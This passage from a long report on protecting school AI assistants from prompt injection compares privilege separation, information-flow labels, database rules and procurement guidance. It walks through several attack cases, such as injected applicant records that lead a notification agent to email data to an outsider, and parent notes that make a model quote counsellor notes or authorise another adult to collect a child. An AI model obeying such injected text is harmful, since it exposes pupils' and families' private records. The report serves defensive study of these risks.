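Dividing the agent clearly provided most of the protection. It is uncertain whether the structured format adds any more, because the difference is only two attacks. All three defences may also be somewhat less effective than they appear. The researchers selected attacks that had worked once on a single agent, but models vary between runs, so some of these attacks would probably have failed a second time without any defence.

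Cheng and Tsao describe the protection as independent of the model's behaviour. This is true of the reader, which has no email tool, but less true of the second agent, which reads the summaries. In the full design, 63.7% of the summaries contained injected material. The second agent did not act on any of it, but this depended partly on the model and on how the summary presented the material. In Willison's pattern, the privileged model would have seen only the names of the summaries. The contest's participants also had no reason to write attacks designed to survive a summary, and Cheng and Tsao did not test any.

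Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most defences of this general type only on fixed sets of attacks. In June 2026, they published an adaptive test of Progent, which checks tool calls against permission rules but does not divide the model. With a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to deceive it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Under standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers tried only one adaptive method, which may have been weak.

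### Short hints between the two models

A strict division can leave the acting model without information it needs. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the reading model send short hints to the acting model. The reading model, called the Explore Agent, sees the untrusted text and everything the acting model, called the Safe Agent, has done so far. It then suggests what the Safe Agent needs to know for its next step, in at most 100 or 200 characters depending on the test. A detector screens each hint for injections. The design relies on the researchers' observation that attacks on the latest models tend to need long texts.

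| Test | Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Undivided | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undivided | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | Undivided | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

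Twin Agent recovered nearly all the lost usefulness, but the comparison overstates its advantage. In the software test, the two-model design completed no tasks because the acting model received no information from the bug report, not even by reference as in Willison's pattern. The researchers also gave CaMeL three attempts to produce a working program instead of the usual ten, although the original paper had reported only about 35% in this setting. Twin Agent's score also fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on AgentDojo tasks that involve Slack, which its average doesn't show.

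The customer-records test is the closest to an institution's record system. It had 60 tasks, so 3.3% means that two attacks succeeded.

Hu and colleagues also attacked their own design. They used a model to refine hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to do damage, then injected instructions for the Explore Agent to copy those hints. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied them every time. The complete attack succeeded in 11 of 232 software tasks (4.7%). The researchers repeated each of the 11 successful attacks five times and none worked again, so chance played a large part. Twin Agent costs about twice as much as an undivided agent, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee.

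Limiting the length of hints would probably help less with absence notes, because many are shorter than 100 characters and a hint could contain the whole note. When a question has a predictable set of answers, the fixed list is safer and cheaper.

### Several separated agents working together

In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, an agent with little power passed injected work to a more powerful one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this can happen even when every agent uses CaMeL.

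Their example has a coordinating agent, an agent that reads a database of job applicants, and an agent that sends notifications. A user asks the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contains injected text, but the first two agents follow their original plans because neither planning model reads the data. The coordinating agent then includes the summary in its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats the whole instruction as a trusted request, so it adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

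The researchers repaired this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repaired version. One of the five, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any defence, so these attacks were too weak to show whether it needs one.

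An institution that buys separately protected agents from several vendors therefore also has to check what they pass to each other.

### What formal proofs establish

Unlike a test of particular attacks, a proof can cover every attack within its stated assumptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes CaMeL in a mathematical model of AI agents, and in its example an injected prompt cannot change the subject or body of a message. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to reach verdicts on 25 small example agents. The proofs assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which text the language model obeys and when.

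Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but never obeys untrusted text. Two runs of an agent form a leak if the attacker supplies the same text in both, the user's private data differ, and the attacker observes different behaviour, which lets the attacker tell the two sets of data apart. An agent is "relatively secure" if, for every leak it has, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two sets of data, possibly in response to different text from the attacker.

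This definition allows disclosures that the user intended. If an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who obtains the calendar by injection gains nothing they couldn't have gotten by requesting a meeting. But if the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, the assistant fails, because the reference agent would not have leaked it.

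| Design | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses its sending tools when it first reads outside text | Secure | The software denies the injected call |
| The agent loses them some time after reading it | Leaks | The injected call can go out in between |
| Dual LLM without tags on data | Leaks | The quarantined model can quote private data in an answer that the plan sends |
| Dual LLM with tags like CaMeL's | Secure if the attacker cannot see refused requests | The software refuses every message that contains private data, including honest replies |
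| The same, but the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The choice of branch reveals private data |
| The user approves the use of a tool | Leaks | An injected call can use up the approval |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure, except for its timing | Only the approved text can leave |
| The software marks outside text as untrusted | Leaks unless the model respects the marks | The marks themselves block nothing |

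Separating the two models does not by itself stop a school's assistant from disclosing a counsellor's notes in the replies it drafts. If the quarantined model reads a parent's note together with the counsellor's notes on the child, instructions in the parent's note can make it quote the counsellor in the reply. The privileged model receives none of this text and sends the draft as planned. To prevent this, the school must either keep the counsellor's notes from the quarantined model or use software that tracks which drafts could contain them.

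The first design in the table is the easiest to adopt because it needs only one model. An assistant could lose its email tool as soon as it reads a parent's note, and regain it only in a new session that contains none of the old text. Dongol proves that this works for any plan when each injection consists of a single tool call and the model's choice of when to obey does not depend on private data. The proof also assumes that showing an answer to the user has no effect an attacker can see. That assumption did not hold in EchoLeak, because the answer loaded an image.

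"Secure" in these verdicts describes only what an assistant reveals. An assistant that refuses every request is secure, and so is one that deletes records because of an injection but reveals nothing. The basic definition also depends on which secrets an attacker could tell apart with some input, but not on how much the attacker learns at once. If the reference agent tells callers whether they have guessed a code correctly, an assistant that reveals the entire code after an injection still counts as secure. Dongol gives a stricter definition under which it does not.

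### False summaries, open-ended tasks and cost

Privilege separation limits what an assistant does, but the quarantined model can still write a false summary that a person may act on. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this problem from their aims. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may pass an injected instruction on to the reader, who could carry it out with their own account. They propose scanning the assistant's answers for suspicious content, but such a check has the same weaknesses as other filters. It is probably more useful to keep the original note one click away and have staff read it before they do anything they cannot undo.

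Some tasks are hard to plan before a model has read the text, such as when an administrator asks the assistant to deal with whatever parents have requested in their notes. A program can handle part of this with branches. If a parent asks for homework, the assistant sends it, and if a parent asks for a meeting, the assistant offers three meeting times. The parent's text can select a branch but cannot add one. This is safe if each branch does only what that parent could properly have requested at the school office, and if any note that fits no branch goes to a member of staff.

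Open-ended requests remain a problem. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open question in the field is how to handle tasks that require an agent to act on untrusted content. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action, which brings back approval fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose assistants are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current class of language models, so they advise institutions to build agents for particular applications instead. This seems good advice for a school office, where staff ask many of the same questions every week.

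Better models also reduce the loss of usefulness. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points, still a substantial loss, for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for data it has not seen, so developers must describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance.

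Separation is also slower and more expensive, because two models do work that one did before. Tallam and Miller estimated in 2025 that reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary software where the data have a regular format. Both ideas suit a school. They also suggest putting a hundred texts into one prompt for the quarantined model. This would save money but remove the isolation between records, because one note containing an injection could change the answers for the other ninety-nine.

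The policies also need upkeep, and an organization with hundreds of tools may end up with inconsistent rules. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) helps somewhat by checking a CaMeL program before it runs. The software converts the program into a map of its possible steps and tests that map against rules about the whole task. A school could require, for example, that no email with pupil data goes out unless the head teacher has approved it at an earlier step. If the program breaks a rule, the software gives the privileged model a sequence of steps that leads to the violation, and the model tries to repair the program. This avoids running a long task that would fail at the end, but the check simplifies loops and so sometimes rejects a safe program.

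Somebody still has to decide on the rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is wary of any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Few school offices could write their own rules, so most would depend on the ones that came with the product.

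## Labels on data and limits on access

An institution can also limit an AI assistant through the account it uses and the data it receives. The database or other conventional software enforces these limits, so they hold even when the assistant follows an injected instruction. They range from an ordinary account with few privileges to labels that stay with each piece of data throughout a task.

### Least privilege

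*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations. It applies least privilege and other long-established principles to eleven published attacks on agents, and identifies excess privileges as a cause of six. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* also advises developers to limit a model's functions, permissions and autonomy to what is necessary.

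The fictional school's assistant needs only a read-only account to report who was away last week and why. With that account, it cannot copy one family's data into a record that another family can open. Row-level security should apply to this account, unlike the one in the Supabase demonstration. The school can also limit the account to a view, a saved query that works like a table, containing only the names, dates, codes and notes of last week's absences. If 70 pupils were away, an injection could then expose 70 short entries instead of 900 full records.

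Many products instead give the assistant the privileges of whoever is asking, as ServiceNow's agents do by default. This doesn't stop instructions in an outsider's text when the person asking is an administrator, as in AppOmni's test. The administrator's account can read every row, so the assistant can disclose all 900 records without exceeding the administrator's rights.

An inherited role can exempt an agent from a protection that the institution has set up. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares tax returns from a database of receipts. A rule lets receipts leave the database only in results that combine at least two people's data, but it exempts superusers. The agent has inherited a superuser's role, so a query about one person's receipt passes the rule as written, without any attack. If a school exempted administrators from its privacy rules, an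 assistant that inherited their role would also be exempt, and administrators are the staff most likely to use it. The assistant therefore needs its own account, with only those of the administrator's rights that the task requires.

Limiting access requires knowing the task in advance, however. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can list the necessary permissions once because an app has a fixed purpose. An agent may receive a different task with every request. A second model could write the permissions each time, but nobody can yet verify that they match what the user meant. A school office repeats many of its requests, so it could probably manage with a few accounts, such as one for attendance reports and one for letters home.

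Even with a well-chosen account, the assistant has to read the 70 notes, some of which mention illnesses. The account's permissions determine whether the assistant may read the notes, but not where their contents may go afterwards. This matters because the same paper marks an unsafe flow of information in all eleven attacks.

### Secrecy labels and trust labels

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and blocks any action that the labels forbid. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, an agent they built at Microsoft on this principle. Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels:

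- The secrecy label is either public or secret.
- The trust label is trusted if the data come from a reliable source, and untrusted if an attacker could have influenced them.

A parent's absence note is secret and untrusted. An attendance code that a teacher picks from a list is secret and trusted, while the school's published term dates are public and trusted.

When the software combines data, it labels the result secret if any of the data is secret, and untrusted if any of it is untrusted. The same rule applies to whatever a model writes, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the output. A single absence note therefore makes the whole prompt untrusted, along with every tool request the model produces from it.

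Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for a school, since Anna's mother may read Anna's record but not Ben's. FIDES can instead use a list of permitted readers as the secrecy label. Combined data may then go only to people who are on every list:

{Anna's mother, office} ∩ {Ben's father, office} = {office}

A summary of both notes can appear on the administrator's screen, but the assistant may not send it to either family.

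FIDES allows a tool call only if the call's labels satisfy a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The first permits a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. The second permits data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read them. This rule does not stop a note from triggering an email, but it limits what the email can reveal.

In FIDES, as in CaMeL, the planning model can leave untrusted text in a named variable and have a second model without tools process it. FIDES hides only values that would make the prompt's labels stricter, so the planning model still sees the trusted parts of a record. The planning model can also open a variable and read the text, but the prompt then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks later actions that require a trusted prompt.

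### The absence note under these rules

Suppose the school applies both rules to everything that leaves the office. The address and the decision to send an email must be trusted, but the wording may draw on untrusted text. The administrator asks the assistant to list last week's absences and to email one parent a confirmation of their child's absence. The table shows what the policy permits, depending on whether the planning model has read the notes itself.

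| Action | Labels of the data | Planning model has read the notes | Notes stay in variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the notes | Secret, untrusted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarizing them for the administrator | Secret, untrusted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Emailing the parent | Secret, but this parent may read them; untrusted | Blocked | Allowed |
| Exporting all records to an outside address | Secret; trusted and untrusted mixed, so untrusted | Blocked | Blocked |

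The software lets the model read the notes, because reading changes nothing outside the system and the administrator is permitted to see them all. Whether it allows the email depends on whether the model has already read the notes. If it has, one of them could have prompted the request, so the software blocks the email or asks the administrator to approve it. If the notes stay in variables, the software allows the email unless it includes anything about another child, because only the administrator's question can have led to it and the address comes from a contact list that staff have checked. The software always blocks the export, because the outside recipient is not permitted to read the records.

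A note can still distort the summary, as in other designs that separate the models. FIDES also tracks only the data an action carries, not what an observer can infer from the action itself. If the assistant writes to parents only when a counsellor has recorded a concern, any email reveals that there is a concern, whatever the message contains.

### Security and usefulness of FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because FIDES's planning model sometimes opened a variable and followed the injected text inside. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The researchers counted successes by reviewing the benchmark's results by hand, and excluded attempts that the policy blocked, actions that it permitted, and injections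 that changed only the text of a message.

The protection had a price, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four settings, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with the same checks but 34 points fewer than the unprotected one. Some of these failures were intentional, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so FIDES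 would probably reduce task completion less with today's models.

The perfect security result also depends on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every attack. A school does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use, and this method does not protect against attacks in a field that the school wrongly marks as trusted.

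### Rules inside the database

FIDES protects only tasks that run through its own software. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) proposed Data Flow Control, which would put rules about how data may be used into the database, where they would apply to every query from any agent or employee.

A rule applies to specified tables and sets a condition on the source rows behind each line of a query's result. If a line fails the condition, the database drops that line or cancels the whole query. In one example, a US law requires published school statistics to be broken down by ethnicity and other characteristics, so the database cancels any query that combines students of different ethnicities in one figure. An access rule could not do this, because the analyst is entitled to read all the rows and only the combination is prohibited.

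One proposed defense against prompt injection adds a column to every table that records whether somebody has sanitized the row. Rows that users or agents write start as unsanitized. The database drops any line of a result that draws on an unsanitized row, so injected text never reaches the model.

Recording the full origin of every result can make queries thousands of times slower. Data Flow Control avoids this by rewriting each query so that the database checks the rule while it computes the answer. The June 2026 version also covers rules for adding and changing records. In that version, Summers measured almost no slowdown on average across five database systems. In another test, 30% of 1,000 updates made a forbidden change to a record's status. The database rule and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both caught all of them, but the rule was about 100 times faster.

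Speed is therefore no obstacle, but the rule against unsanitized rows is too broad for the school. It would remove every absence with a parent's note from the administrator's report, including the date and code if they are in the same row. The school could keep the notes in a separate table, so that reports using only the codes would still work. It could also mark notes as sanitized after a program has checked them for suspicious patterns, but that program would have the same weaknesses as any other filter. Both versions of Data Flow Control also check one query at a time, so they cannot track a note from the database into an email and would complement an agent like FIDES rather than replace it.

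### When almost every row is untrusted

Trust labels seem poorly suited to a record system because, as a commenter on the Supabase attack pointed out, outsiders' text is nearly everywhere in it. Any entry that a parent supplied can make the whole prompt untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion," where the strictest labels end up on everything and no longer help distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. The ordinary agent in the FIDES tests had this problem once the policy checks were on. Almost any message it read blocked its later actions, and it completed 20% of the Slack tasks instead of 93%.

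If each field is labelled separately, an absence's date and code can go into the planning model's prompt while the note stays in a variable. The assistant can then count absences and send the totals without any untrusted text in that prompt. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested this kind of labelling on simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit. They marked posts and issue descriptions written by users as untrusted and the rest of the page, such as buttons, as trusted. Depending on the model and website, injections diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases. None diverted the agent that used the labels, and it completed 50% to 85% of its tasks without asking for approval. However, its tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, which it could do without reading what users had written.

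A school would also have to decide how to label short fields that parents fill in. A date or telephone number in the correct format has no room for an instruction, so the software can check the format and mark the entry as trusted for this purpose. An address line is harder to check because it can contain almost any words.

When the assistant needs information from a note, it can use typed extraction, which restricts the form of the answer, as the list of six reasons for absence did. FIDES includes this form in the label and ranks forms by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no to influence an action.

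These small answers add up, since ten yes-or-no questions about one note let its author choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. Even limiting the assistant to a single yes-or-no answer doesn't prevent harm if a note can make it answer yes to "Does this authorize another adult to collect the child?" and the assistant then updates the list of permitted adults. The policy therefore has to consider the action that follows as well as the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well restricting answers works.

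The objection is therefore strongest for tasks in which the assistant must read a text before choosing its next step. In AgentDojo, these made up 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. A school that mainly wants attendance reports would lose little, but one that wants the assistant to carry out parents' requests would often find them blocked. Better tracking might eventually help, for instance by removing one input and checking whether the model's action changes, but for now the only safe assumption is that every input influenced the output.

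### Exceptions and fewer requests for approval

Information-flow control blocks some legitimate tasks, so it allows controlled exceptions. Endorsement treats a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and declassification releases a particular piece of secret data.

Kolluri and colleagues used endorsement in Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES and designed to interrupt the user as little as possible. Its planning model receives information about the labels and the policy. Before opening a variable, the model must justify doing so and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, or open it without endorsement and seek approval for later actions that the policy would block. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

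An experiment on AgentDojo compared four agents using OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary agent asked for approval before every action with consequences, while the other three asked only when an action did not satisfy the policy.

| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
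| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone cut approvals by a third without changing how many tasks the ordinary agent completed. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was small with o3-mini but larger with o4-mini, where approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2 and task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. If the fictional school achieved the same reduction as Prudentia did with o3-mini, its 40 daily requests would drop to about 14, few enough that an administrator might still read them with some care.

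These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every request. The design's security depends on the user noticing and refusing hostile requests. An attacker cannot make the software skip a request, because the labels trigger it, but might influence what the user sees on the screen. Endorsing a text also marks all of it as trusted, including any hostile sentence it contains. An administrator can check a two-line note properly, but is unlikely to read 70 notes as carefully before endorsing them together.

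A parent's login shows who wrote a note, but the note still needs to be read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that proving where text came from does not prove that it is safe.

Declassification is harder to automate. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, included it in FlowSeal, which labels records by owner based on where the data came from, not on a model's judgment of what seems sensitive. Software outside the agent's model intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Where necessary, a separate model that cannot see the conversation compares the proposed text with the protected records. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9%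 for the best alternative. The researchers tested manipulative requests but excluded prompt injection, so their results support secrecy labels but provide little evidence about hostile notes.

### Who would assign the labels in a school

No school office could label every note by hand, so the software would have to label each entry according to the column it is stored in. The vendor of the record system is best placed to set the default labels because it designed the columns. It knows, for example, that attendance codes come from a fixed list and that parents type the reasons for absence.

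The school would still have to decide who may read each kind of record. Its data manager could specify that only counsellors and the head teacher may read counselling notes, and the software would apply the same restriction to anything derived from those notes. The school would also have to label any fields it has added. These should be secret and untrusted by default, so that forgetting to label one is inconvenient rather than dangerous.

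Trust labels based on who typed an entry would be unreliable. A secretary who pastes a parent's email into a staff comment puts the parent's words in the database under a staff account, and records imported from another school may arrive without any information about their authors. Marking all free text as untrusted, whoever entered it, is safer. This has little downside, since staff normally write comments for colleagues, not as instructions for an assistant.

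### Guidance for schools that buy AI products

Public guidance for schools covers permissions and security testing, but apparently not labels on user-written text. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, apply to administrative tools as well as those for pupils. Under the security standards, products should resist jailbreaking by users, prevent unauthorized changes to their functions, and let administrators set permission levels for each user. The security section also mentions adversarial attacks in general terms, but not instructions in stored records. A vendor could meet the permissions requirement with an assistant that inherits the administrator's rights.

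Australia and New Zealand share an assessment of school software called Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S). Its AI module requires companies to test regularly for prompt injection, according to ST4S, although the scheme cannot yet assess every use of AI. The Victorian Department of Education requires schools to check for an assessment report before they buy or renew software, so the results can influence purchases. But a test shows only how an assistant responded to certain attacks, not whether the software would block a data export if another attack succeeded.

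The US Department of Education has given school districts little guidance on buying AI, according to Education Week (2026). Some districts have made their own rules. Chicago, for example, blocks AI products it has not approved. Many others lack the capacity to check vendors' claims or negotiate protective contracts, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* points out. Checklists can help such districts. One question in CITE's *AI Implementation Checklist for IT Teams* is whether a district can restrict an AI tool's autonomous actions by role or user group. This is a useful question about least privilege, but it concerns the tool's user, not the author of the text the tool reads.

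Districts can ask vendors about both through an existing standard security questionnaire, which CoSN's *Using the K-12CVAT* (2024) explains. They can send it before a purchase or renewal, and it has yes-or-no questions with space for explanations. A district could add one question about which free-text fields reach the model and another about which actions the software refuses once the model has read them.
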